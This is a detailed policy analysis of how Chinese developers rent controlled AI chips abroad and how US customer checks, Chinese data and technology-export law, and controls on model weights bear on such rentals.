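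Brokers played a larger part in deals that the Wall Street Journal described in August 2024. A former bitcoin miner in Singapore raised money from investors in Dubai and the United States and put more than 300 servers with H100s in a data center in Brisbane, Australia. Three weeks later, a company in Beijing was using them. If each server held the usual eight chips, the cluster was about three times the size that now requires a license. Some of the deals went through marketplaces that kept both sides anonymous, and brokers said that even they might not know who the buyer really was.

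The developer that flew hard drives to Malaysia in 2025 rented through a local company with Malaysian directors. A check of the company register alone would have found no link to China. But the data center knew who its customer was, because it had suggested the arrangement.

Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, relays a CBS News report from November that Nvidia sells its most advanced chips to companies that appear to be American-owned but are controlled by Chinese entities. Nvidia reportedly lists some of them as "preferred" or "elite" partners. The report concerns chip buyers, but a cloud operator that checked only a tenant's registered owner would also mistake such a company for an American one. Chinese control of apparently American companies also matters for the November rule, which exempts companies headquartered in the United States from the license requirement for Malaysia and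 four other countries.

In most of the large documented rentals, the operator knew its customer. Indosat said it had put INF Tech through its usual checks, and Apex is named in Megaspeed's internal records. These cases may not be typical, since journalists are less likely to discover a customer that has hidden its identity from everyone. Still, they suggest that the problem with big clusters is often that the operator has little reason to pass on what it knows.

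### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American IaaS providers verify the identity of every foreign customer. It was mainly concerned with hackers, who rent servers for an attack and quickly move on to others. The proposal would also have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

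AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, from an online collection of AI policies, reproduces the text. Before opening an account, a provider would have had to obtain:

- the customer's name, address, email address and telephone number
- for a company, the country under whose laws it was organized
- the places from which the customer would use the service
- the means and source of payment
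- the beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercise substantial control over the customer or own at least 25 percent of it

The provider would also have recorded the internet addresses from which the customer logged in, with dates and times. It would have had to check the customer's identity against documents or other evidence. If it still had doubts, it would have needed procedures for refusing, restricting, monitoring or closing the account. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to run the same checks.

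If a provider had put these questions to Apex, it might not have learned where Apex's ultimate parent is headquartered, which is the fact the export rules depend on. Apex is a Singapore company, and its parent, Alibaba, is publicly listed and may have no individual owner with a 25 percent stake. The provider might have learned of the connection to China from the people who control Apex, or from the places where they planned to use the service. But the list did not include a question about the ultimate parent's headquarters, though one would be easy to add.

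The proposal also applied only to American providers and their resellers. It would have covered a cluster that Microsoft rents out in Virginia, which the November rule does not cover, but not Datasection's chips in Osaka, which the November rule does.

Commerce does not seem to have finished the rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting requirement, but the identity checks rested on a different order, which he had signed in January 2021. Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year lists three priorities for BIS, on AI exports, copper tariffs and drones, and none on cloud customers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of the department's 2026 agenda, does not mention the proposal among pending, completed or withdrawn rules.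 The proposal looks dormant, although the summary concentrates on trade and may have left it out for that reason.

American providers have no general duty to verify who rents chips inside the United States. The Cloud Security Act would let them report suspected misuse but would not require them to look for it.

### What usage records reveal

Ordinary billing already lets providers monitor and limit each customer's computing power, as Heim and Egan argue in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*. If a customer reserves 2,304 Blackwells for 30 days, the chips could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations on 16-bit numbers at full speed, so the provider knows that any training run on them was smaller. At a more realistic 30 percent of full speed, the total is 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, one and a half times the number used to pre-train Kimi K2.

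A provider cannot tell from a customer's bill whether the customer was training a model, but it can get some indication from electricity use and network traffic between servers, which it can measure without reading the customer's data. Pre-training keeps both high for weeks. When a company serves a chatbot, both tend to rise and fall with the number of users, and much less traffic passes between the copies of the model. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognize because most of the chips are generating answers, as they would be for a chatbot.

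The November rule mostly does not require providers to distinguish training models from running them, because it covers both. A provider needs to know only how many chips its Chinese customers use. But the rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems. Training a large recommender also keeps many chips busy and communicating, so a provider may not be able to tell it from training a language model using outside measurements. To apply the exception, the provider may have to rely on the customer's word or inspect the work.

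Usage records are most helpful for deciding whom to investigate. If a trading company founded last year keeps 3,000 chips busy around the clock, the provider has good reason to ask who is behind it. The records can also show that several accounts with the same provider are working on the same job. They don't help when a developer divides its work among several providers, because each sees only its own part. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on cloud companies' role in AI regulation, gives this as a reason to link accounts reliably to particular people and companies. Someone, most likely a government agency that receives reports from all the providers, would then have to compare their records.

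### Large clusters, small accounts and the threshold

A developer that wants to rent 2,000 connected chips for six months has to negotiate with the operator, agree on a payment schedule and usually talk to the operator's engineers. It is very hard to do this without the operator learning something about the developer.

Small accounts attract much less attention. A developer could in principle get 760 H100s, just above the November rule's limit, by renting one eight-chip server through each of 95 accounts. Matching the 20,000 chips on which Moonshot reportedly trained Kimi K3 would take 2,500 accounts. But servers rented separately usually don't share the fast network that pre-training requires. A control that missed every small account would still leave Chinese companies with valuable computing power, mainly for experiments and for serving users.

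Checking large customers also costs much less relative to what they pay. An operator can rent at most 333 B200s to Chinese customers without a license. At the price in Tencent's contracts, about $3.10 per chip-hour, that many chips cost $9 million a year, so a $50,000 investigation of a tenant renting all of them would cost about half a percent of one year's rent. A server with eight B200s costs about $25 an hour. If a customer wants it for an afternoon, even a $100 identity check could use up the provider's profit.

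*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) argues against a threshold low enough to capture every AI model, because it would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. It accepts that some malicious users would go unnoticed as a result. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes a threshold, but with stricter rules for use above it. Providers would log all of that use under verified identities and refuse it to anyone unverified, and regulators would inspect the logs. The proposal is meant to let governments pause frontier AI development altogether, which requires much closer supervision than a rule about Chinese customers would.

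A reporting threshold can easily be too high. The 2023 executive order set a provisional threshold at models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. Kimi K2 and probably K3 were trained with at most a tenth as many operations. Even the 36,000 B200s that ByteDance reportedly planned to use in Malaysia would have been slightly below the cluster threshold, counting 16-bit operations. A provider following this rule would not have had to report any of the Chinese rentals documented so far.

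The November rule's limit is far lower. A cluster just under it, running at 30 percent of full speed, would need about 14 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But providers should probably start checking customers at a smaller size than the one that requires a license. The preamble leaves unclear whether BIS counts all the Chinese customers in a data center together. If it does, the operator also has to know which of its smaller customers are Chinese.

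An operator renting out 10,000 H100s could check its customers from largest to smallest and stop once the unchecked accounts together used fewer than 758 chips. If none of the checked customers was Chinese, the operator would be under the limit even if all the others were. This would take a few weeks with 20 large tenants, but an operator with 5,000 customers renting two chips each would have to check more than 4,600 of them. If BIS instead counted each customer separately, the operator could skip checking small accounts unless it suspected that several belonged to the same company.

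Marketplaces would have the most trouble with the stricter way of counting. They could limit unverified customers to a server or two and ask for ownership documents from anyone who wants more. This would prevent an anonymous customer from reserving a large cluster, though a determined developer could still open many accounts.

### Whether the checks are workable

Supporters of customer checks usually point to banks, which many countries require to vet their customers and report suspicious transactions. When it announced the 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that several industries already have similar requirements. Cloud companies have an advantage over banks. *Governing Through the Cloud* finds that frontier AI involves relatively few customers, mostly large corporations. A provider can investigate these thoroughly and leave most of its other customers alone.

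Some evidence also suggests that checks change what companies do. The two small American providers that turned away ByteDance and China Telecom recognized them without any legal duty to check. But the developer with the hard drives got around stricter checks in Malaysia with the operator's help.

Critics doubt that identity checks will stop people who are trying to hide. In 2021, when Commerce first asked for comments on identifying cloud customers, some of the 21 respondents said hackers were skilled enough to avoid verification. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, supported the aim of the later proposal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but expected its methods to be ineffective. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought good security practices would work better than identity checks. These objections are strongest for hackers, who need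 only a few servers for a short time. A company training a large model needs hundreds or thousands of connected chips for weeks, which gives the provider much more time and reason to investigate.

Chinese developers can also disguise themselves better than most hackers. Tan mentions shell companies that conceal a customer's owners and software that hides where a user logs in from. *Governing Through the Cloud* adds that AI might be used to forge business documents. An operator renting out a $9 million cluster can visit the tenant's office, ask for audited accounts and trace the source of its money. A careful front company might pass these checks, but most operators would at least learn if a new tenant had no visible business of its own.

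Nobody has published a good estimate of what the November rule's checks will cost. Most commenters in 2021 expected identity checks to be a burden, and the Chamber asked Commerce to assess the cost to small businesses. Part of the cost is getting ownership information, since company registers in some countries don't name the real owners. Kharon reads BIS's May 2025 guidance as requiring companies to look actively for hidden Chinese ownership. Kharon sells ownership screening, so it has a commercial interest in that reading, but the November rule has since made the duty explicit.

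The 2024 proposal would have had a greater effect on privacy. Providers would have had to keep home addresses, payment details and login times for at least two years after a customer closed its account or stopped using it. They would have had to protect these records and limit who could see them, but the purpose of keeping them was to make them available to American investigators. Some commenters asked how this would fit with European and Californian privacy law, and Commerce answered that those laws either didn't protect the information or made exceptions for it. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, predicted that the rules would worry allies as well as adversaries, partly because so many countries depend on American cloud companies. Checking only large corporate customers would avoid most of the personal data but still reveal commercial secrets, such as how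 much computing power a company uses and when.

If only American providers had to collect and report this information, customers who objected could switch to foreign ones. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the identity checks in this kind of rule but wanted BIS to delay the monitoring of AI models until allies adopted matching rules. The November rule makes switching less of a problem for controlled chips because it also applies to foreign operators. To avoid it, a customer has to find an operator willing to break the rules or one inside the United States.

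Penalties may be more effective than paperwork at getting operators and suppliers to share what they know. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) finds that export enforcement increasingly focuses on companies that ignored warning signs. Bills in Congress would raise the maximum civil penalty to $1.2 million per violation or four times the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and give the government ten years instead of five to bring a case. They would also reward whistleblowers. Such rewards could be especially useful for rentals, because a data center's sales staff and engineers often know who the tenant is, even when the contract names someone else.

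## How Chinese law and politics limit training abroad

Even with a US license, a Chinese company that wants to train a model in Johor has to get its data and training software out of China. The Chinese government regulates both and also presses companies to use Chinese chips.

### The rules on sending data abroad

China's data-export rules are based on three laws. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and payment networks, to keep personal information and "important data" in China unless they pass a government security assessment. The Data Security Law of 2021 ranks data by the harm a leak could do. Its highest category, core data, concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy and major public interests. The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, gives companies three main ways to send personal information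 abroad. They can pass an assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, sign that regulator's standard contract with the foreign recipient, or get a certificate from an approved body.

Important data is the hardest category to identify. Regulations in force since January 2025 define it by field, group, region, precision or scale, and by whether a leak or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. Regulators for each industry then specify which data qualifies. For cars, this includes video from outside the vehicle that shows faces or license plates.

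In March 2024 the Cyberspace Administration relaxed the rules. A company no longer has to treat its data as "important" unless the authorities have told it to or have published a list that covers the data. Free trade zones may also list the data that need approval and allow the rest to be exported without it. For most companies, the 2024 provisions set the following thresholds, counted from 1 January each year.

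| What the company sends abroad | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Personal information on fewer than 100,000 people, none of it sensitive | No filing |
| The same on 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certificate |
| Sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certificate |
| Personal information on 1 million people or more, or sensitive information on 10,000 or more | Security assessment |
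| Any important data | Security assessment |

Sensitive information includes health records, financial accounts, location histories and anything about children under 14. Detailed rules for the certificate and amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that raised the maximum fines both took effect in January 2026.

### What a company can train on in Johor

Uploading data from China to a rented server in Malaysia or flying it there on hard drives counts as an export. But most pre-training text for large models is public. A web crawl contains the names of millions of people, so a company that collected one in Beijing and uploaded it might in principle need an assessment. The company can avoid this by collecting the text on the overseas server, because the export rules cover information gathered or produced in the course of business in China. Program code and mathematics problems, which developers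 use heavily in reinforcement learning, contain little personal information.

Companies can also send data on foreign users out of China. The 2024 provisions exempt foreign records that a company brings into China for processing and sends out again, provided it adds no Chinese personal information or important data. ByteDance can therefore train TikTok's recommender system in Malaysia on what foreign users watch, but it would need an assessment to send the records of Douyin, the Chinese version of the app. As a result, the exception for recommender systems in the US rule of November 2026 is mostly useful for products with foreign users.

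Chatbot conversations can quickly reach the limits on exporting personal information. If a company wants to send abroad the conversations of 200,000 Chinese users, and one in 20 of them asked about an illness, the file contains health information on 10,000 people and needs a security assessment. Properly anonymized records no longer count as personal information, but free text in which people describe their own lives is hard to anonymize. A company can instead study the conversations in China, write new training examples that resemble them, and send only those examples abroad.

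Tom's Hardware reports that private data cannot leave China at all. The law is less strict than that, but for a company with hundreds of millions of users the effect is much the same. According to the article, companies train the model abroad, bring the weights back to China, tune the model there on Chinese user data and run it on Chinese chips. Tuning takes far fewer chips than pre-training, so a company can often do it with the hardware it already has in China.

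INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta raises harder legal questions because the company develops AI for finance and health. Chinese financial regulators are drafting guidelines that would prohibit banks and insurers from using personal information as training data, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Patient records are sensitive, and large collections of them may count as "important data" under Chinese law. INF Tech could still train on research papers, market prices and foreign data, but nobody has reported what it used.

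Chinese authorities can't easily see what is in an encrypted upload. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, describes one way they find out. A company that suffers a data breach abroad has to notify the Chinese people affected and then explain to regulators how their records got there. This would rarely happen with a training set that only a few engineers handle.

Inspections in China may be a greater threat. In early December 2026, China's police ministry reported problems with training data at more than 60 percent of the companies it had examined, according to IT之家's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026). The findings suggest that many of these companies follow the data rules loosely and that the police have started checking. But the figure covers many kinds of problems, so it doesn't show that companies were illegally sending data abroad.

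### Controls on exporting AI technology

China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. According to CSET, the list of technologies that require a license is much longer than the list of banned ones. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added the technology behind personalized recommendations to the license list.

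On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies. The draft's annex, which Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) translates in part, would restrict a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten on mainstream public tests at the time of export

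The draft would also restrict the technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. Companies would need a license to export models of any size trained on important data, and could not export models trained on core data at all.

*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) lists three models above the two-trillion-parameter limit: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. K3 qualifies only by its size or its ranking, since its pre-training probably took no more than a fifth of 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. The draft exempts technology that is already public, which covers the open versions of these models. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu could not use that exemption.

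Under the draft, foreign customers could still use even the restricted models through an app or a programming interface. This would let Chinese developers keep expanding abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft is milder than what officials were considering earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that they had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about possible limits on overseas access to the most advanced models.

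Training on a rented cluster is a harder case than serving foreign customers. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the core question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. For example, a Shanghai developer that wants to train a closed model with three trillion parameters in Osaka must put its training software on a Japanese company's servers, and that software may well be restricted. The catalogue doesn't restrict bringing the finished weights back to Shanghai, because it covers only what leaves China.

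The ministry promises automatic licenses for companies that build and run their own computing centers abroad, for models placed on a company's own overseas cloud, and for "similar" low-risk cases. It did not mention rented clusters. Officials might count them as similar, but a foreign provider physically controls the servers, which is the sort of risk an export official would ask about. The draft would therefore make things easiest for Chinese companies that run their own data centers abroad, although the headquarters test in US law makes those centers the hardest to equip.

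While the ministries work on the final version, the commerce ministry already requires companies to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign control (商务部, 2026). A company that uses its own software on a rented server does none of these things. But many companies rent through foreign subsidiaries, as Alibaba did through Apex in Singapore. A Chinese parent that licenses its training methods to such a subsidiary probably has to register.

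Registration is not a license and so far seems to cause little delay. DeepSeek and MiniMax had both completed it within a week for open releases and overseas licensing, according to 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account affiliated with Chinese state media. MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange. Neither case involved a training run abroad.

### Companies and engineers that want to move

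A Chinese developer could try to escape the US headquarters test by moving its headquarters out of China. Manus, a startup known for its AI agent, moved its head office and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December Meta agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 they prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. In August Manus announced that it had ended the deal and was independent again. According to 荣, the case helped bring about the October draft, and the State Council's new rules on outbound investment, in force since 1 July 2026, give officials more control over companies that try to move their ownership abroad.

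The authorities undid the sale to an American company, but they intervened months after the move to Singapore. A developer might still be able to move there quietly. But it could expect an investigation if it later sought a foreign buyer, and foreign investors will pay less for a company they may not be allowed to buy.

Engineers also face travel limits. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that important AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval to travel abroad. This would make it riskier to plan a training run around a team that flies to the data center. The restriction matters much less to a company with a good network connection, whose engineers can run the whole job from Beijing.

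### The pressure to use Chinese chips

In August 2025 Chinese regulators asked companies to stop placing new orders for Nvidia's AI chips. By November they had barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centers, according to *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips*, which relays a report in The Information. ByteDance had bought more of the chips that year than any other Chinese company. The government also banned foreign AI chips from data centers that receive state money, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2025).

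The reported orders concern purchases and data centers in China, so they give companies a further reason to rent Nvidia chips abroad. Beijing may tolerate this because Chinese chipmakers gain customers at home, while Chinese developers still have Nvidia chips for the work that local chips do badly. eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* (2026) reports that ByteDance is developing its own chips for running finished models, and that Chinese suppliers cannot yet replace Nvidia for frontier training. Alibaba also designs chips, and DeepSeek is working with Huawei to prepare future training runs for Chinese hardware.

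Beijing's tolerance of overseas rentals could end once Chinese chips are good enough for training, because renting Blackwells in Osaka would then take sales from Huawei. Tan already cites Beijing's demand for homegrown chips as one reason American export licenses are losing value as a bargaining tool.

### What a renter stands to lose

Tencent's reported contracts with Datasection are worth about $1.2 billion over three years, or $400 million a year. If the US government ended Tencent's access after the first year and the contracts required Tencent to keep paying, it would owe about $800 million for chips it could not use. If the contracts excuse Tencent when the law changes, Datasection might bear the loss. The companies have not published those terms. An operator that takes on this risk will normally charge more.

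A large prepayment, like those Apex reportedly made to Megaspeed and other companies, worsens the renter's position. Apex's claim on pledged assets would protect it well if a provider simply went bankrupt, but much less if the US government caused the failure and then refused Apex a license to take the chips.

Governments other than Washington can also disrupt the plan. Malaysia is considering its own law on how data centers use advanced chips, and Beijing could refuse to let the training software leave China or tell the company to use Chinese hardware. The order to ByteDance came after the company had spent heavily on Nvidia chips, so a renter can't assume that Beijing will state its wishes before the renter signs a contract. Smaller obstacles add to the cost. Liu Haiyan, a Chinese lawyer, told 第一财经日报 (*AI与算力出海遭遇隐性门槛，律师解读如何穿透审查与架构暗礁*, 2026) that AI companies abroad now face overlapping reviews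 of their investments, technology, data and supply chains, and that regulators look less at labels and more at substance. Some companies have agreed a deal and then had trouble opening a bank account.

American policy is especially hard to plan around for a company deciding on a three-year lease. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes two possible directions for US controls, bargaining with Beijing or strict enforcement, and predicts something in between. Alibaba said on 19 November that the new US rule could affect some of its data center plans abroad and that it was still assessing the consequences, as Chan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

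Short leases would reduce the risk, but large clusters are scarce and operators prefer long contracts. Some buyers have turned instead to smuggled chips, which are expensive and illegal under US law, but no foreign government can cut off access to them once they are in China. AsiaOne reported on 12 November that traders in China had begun stockpiling restricted Nvidia chips because they feared a crackdown.

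### Which models the Chinese rules hold back

The data rules have not prevented large-scale rental. All three laws were in force by the end of 2021, and Chinese companies now rent roughly 670,000 to one million H100-equivalents. No documented rental is known to have failed because Chinese officials refused to let data or software leave the country, though a company would have little reason to publicize a refusal.

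The rules affect general language models least, because their developers can do the expensive stages of training abroad on public text, code and mathematics. The effect is greater for an assistant meant to learn from how Chinese people use it, because the developer has to do that part of the training in China and repeat it for each new version. The most affected models are those that need Chinese data from the start. A carmaker training a driving system on street video from Chinese cities, or a hospital group with millions of scans, may need a security assessment before it can use rented chips in Malaysia.

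The October draft could change this order if officials decide that putting restricted software on a rented cluster is not low-risk. Developers of the largest closed models would then need permission from the Chinese government as well as the US government. Developers that publish their weights could expect an automatic license for the release, but not necessarily for the training run before it.

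## Whether controls on trained models could serve as a backstop

A Chinese developer that trains a model in Johor usually wants a copy in China, where it can run the model on its own chips. Some rentals will escape the November 2026 rule, for example because the operator doesn't know who its customer is or the chips are in Virginia. The US government could still require a license to send the finished weights to China. Sending a file across a border also fits the definition of an export or reexport much better than renting out a machine does.

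The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote a control on trained models into its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which created classification 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced models. BIS reasoned that a hostile country might copy a model's design and code but could not use the model without its weights, which, once stolen, can be "copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously".

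### What 4E091 covered

The classification applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning counted toward the total, but collecting and preparing the training data did not. Anyone sending the weights of such a model to another country needed a license, which BIS would refuse by default unless the destination was one of 18 allied countries. Companies headquartered in the United States or those countries could use a license exception if they stored the weights securely, but Chinese companies could not.

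US law does not automatically cover model weights that a Shanghai company creates in Malaysia. BIS therefore added a foreign direct product rule, which brings foreign-made items under the EAR because of the American technology used to make them. The rule treated a data center as a plant that produces weights and the chips as major components of that plant. If a developer trained a large enough model abroad on controlled chips, the weights fell under the EAR, whoever owned the data center.

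The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted all published weights from its controls, along with closed models trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model. Strong published models could therefore raise the threshold above 10²⁶ operations, but it could not fall below that number.

BIS added a warning sign for cloud providers, number 28 on its list. If a provider helped a company from outside the 19 favored countries (which include the United States) train a model covered by 4E091, it was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one, or it might be aiding and abetting a violation. The promise that the rule required of certain chip buyers also barred them from renting chips to such companies to train these models.

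Companies were supposed to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. Shortly before that date, Jeffrey Kessler told BIS's enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Classification 4E091 stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The foreign direct product rule for weights applied only to 4E091, so it no longer covers anything. There has been no enforcement case from which to judge how well either control works.

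The control would not have covered Kimi K3 even if Moonshot had not released its weights, because its pre-training probably used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A threshold of 10²⁵ would fit Chinese models better, but BIS chose the higher figure because companies around the world already stored models trained with fewer operations, and foreign developers were offering such models.

### Detecting the transfer and finding someone liable

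Training a closed model with 10²⁶ operations on Tencent's 15,000 rented Blackwells would take a little over three months. If BIS brought 4E091 back and Tencent trained such a model, Datasection, the operator, would know from its records that a run of that size was possible, but it would have much more trouble noticing when the weights left its data center.

A model as large as K3, stored at one byte per weight, takes up about 2.8 terabytes. Tencent could send it to China in 37 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection or carry it there on a single hard drive. If Datasection limited outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, the transfer would still take less than three days. The developer would have been sending encrypted checkpoints to China throughout the run, so the transfer of the final model would look like the earlier ones.

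Investigators might find more evidence after the model's release. If Tencent launched a powerful closed model in China, officials could ask where it had trained the model and compare the answer with Datasection's records. But a chatbot with users in China can run on servers in Osaka, so its launch would not prove that Tencent had moved the weights to China.

The developer could also avoid the control without breaking it:

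- It could send the weights to China after 9 × 10²⁵ operations and finish training there. The final model would exceed the threshold, but it would already be in China.
- It could keep the large model in Osaka, have it write training examples, and use them to train a smaller model in China.
- It could leave the model in Osaka and let its customers use it over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the 2025 rule placed no new restrictions on such access.

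A developer that sent a covered model to China would be the reexporter and would need the license. But BIS has little left to threaten a company in Shanghai with, because by default it already refuses to let Chinese companies buy the best chips.

The cloud provider is easier to threaten. In explaining warning sign 28, BIS discussed only American providers whose customers were US subsidiaries of foreign companies, but the warning sign itself isn't limited to those cases. A provider asked to train a 10²⁶-operation closed model for a Shanghai developer could guess where the weights would go, and would have to decide whether to take the job before training began. 4E091 would therefore have worked mainly as a control on very large training rentals. Its advantage over the November rule's limit is that it was based on the size of the training run rather than the speed of the cluster.

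### What happens when the developer publishes the weights

The EAR do not apply to information and software that are "published" as § 734.7 defines the term. If Moonshot puts a model's weights on a public website, anyone may download them, including Moonshot's own engineers in Beijing. A developer could probably publish directly from a rented server in Johor and then download the public copy, without making a transfer that needed a license.

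Leading Chinese developers regularly publish their models' weights. According to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive license and Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 within days of each other in June 2026. The LessWrong essay *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that 4E091 covered only a narrow class of models because it excluded published weights.

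The exclusion also covered some models built from published weights. A company could train published weights further with up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or more in some cases, and keep the result secret without bringing it under 4E091. The high estimate for K3's entire pre-training is also about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer could therefore publish a basic model and keep its most valuable improvements to itself.

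The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) excluded open-weight models from the controls partly because, in January 2025, it knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought open weights helped small companies, such as makers of translation software, and researchers who study the risks of AI. BIS considered these benefits greater than the danger "for now" and said the government would keep watching.

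The exclusion also gives developers a reason to publish their models' weights. A company that would otherwise keep its model closed could avoid the license requirement by releasing the model to everyone, including the military users the control was supposed to keep it from. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall open weights after release, and that users can get around the safeguards by fine-tuning. But publishing also lets competitors offer the same model, so a company like Baidu, which kept ERNIE 5.0 closed, might prefer to look for another way around the rule.

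Removing the exclusion in § 734.7 would not help much, because the US government can't stop Moonshot from publishing in Beijing. It might be able to stop an American company, though Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the exclusion as an expression of First Amendment values. In 2026 some administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Such measures could keep American companies from using K3, but Moonshot would still have it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. If a developer intends to publish a model, the training chips are a much better chokepoint than the weights.

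### The letter to Anthropic

Commerce's 12 June 2026 letter to Anthropic required a license to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, including one in the United States, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. The letter did not rely on 4E091, which was still in the regulations although BIS had said it would not enforce it.

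The government was reacting to a report that users could bypass Fable's safeguards to get help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the demonstration the company had reviewed found only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, the military-intelligence control in § 744.22, concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered all foreigners.

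Commerce had a stronger case for controlling model weights than for controlling remote use. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on the company's servers when a customer uses the model over the internet, so a control on weights alone would not affect ordinary users. To cover those users, Commerce had to treat access to the model as an export.

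The Harvard Law Review article describes that as a considerable stretch, because a user sends a question, gets an answer and never sees the weights. Commerce could reply that someone who collects enough answers can train a similar model on them. The article compares this with reconstructing a program's readable source code from the version a computer runs. That is also possible, but the EAR do not treat giving the runnable version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

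On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether unrestricted models, including open ones, had the same capabilities, and whether Commerce had followed the public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies (the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

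Commerce eased the order on 26 June for Mythos 5, letting Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners use it. Four days later it withdrew the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The withdrawal came a week after the lawsuit, so the case may never settle whether access is an export. Kessler still claimed the power to restrict models in July, when he told a House committee that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", as S&P Global (2026) reported.

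The episode is strong evidence that the government can make an American company withdraw a model within hours, but much weaker evidence that BIS could stop Moonshot from downloading its own weights from Johor. Section 744.22 applies only to items subject to the EAR. Anthropic's models were in the United States, so Commerce could argue that they qualified. With 4E091 gone, BIS has no rule that clearly brings weights made by a Chinese company in Malaysia under US law.

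### Controlling the weights or the rental

The table compares the November rule with a revived 4E091. Unless otherwise noted, the comparison is for rented clusters above the rule's limit and a developer that keeps its model closed.

| What happens | License under § 744.24 | License under a revived 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company trains a 10²⁶-operation model in Osaka and sends it home | Yes | Yes |
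| It does the same in Virginia | No | Yes |
| It trains the model on several unrelated clusters, each below the limit | Probably not | Yes |
| A Singaporean company trains the model and sells the weights to a Chinese one | No | Yes |
| A Chinese company trains a model the size of Kimi K3 in Osaka | Yes | No |
| It trains a larger model there and publishes the weights | Yes | No |
| It leaves the model in Osaka and serves Chinese users from there | Yes | No |

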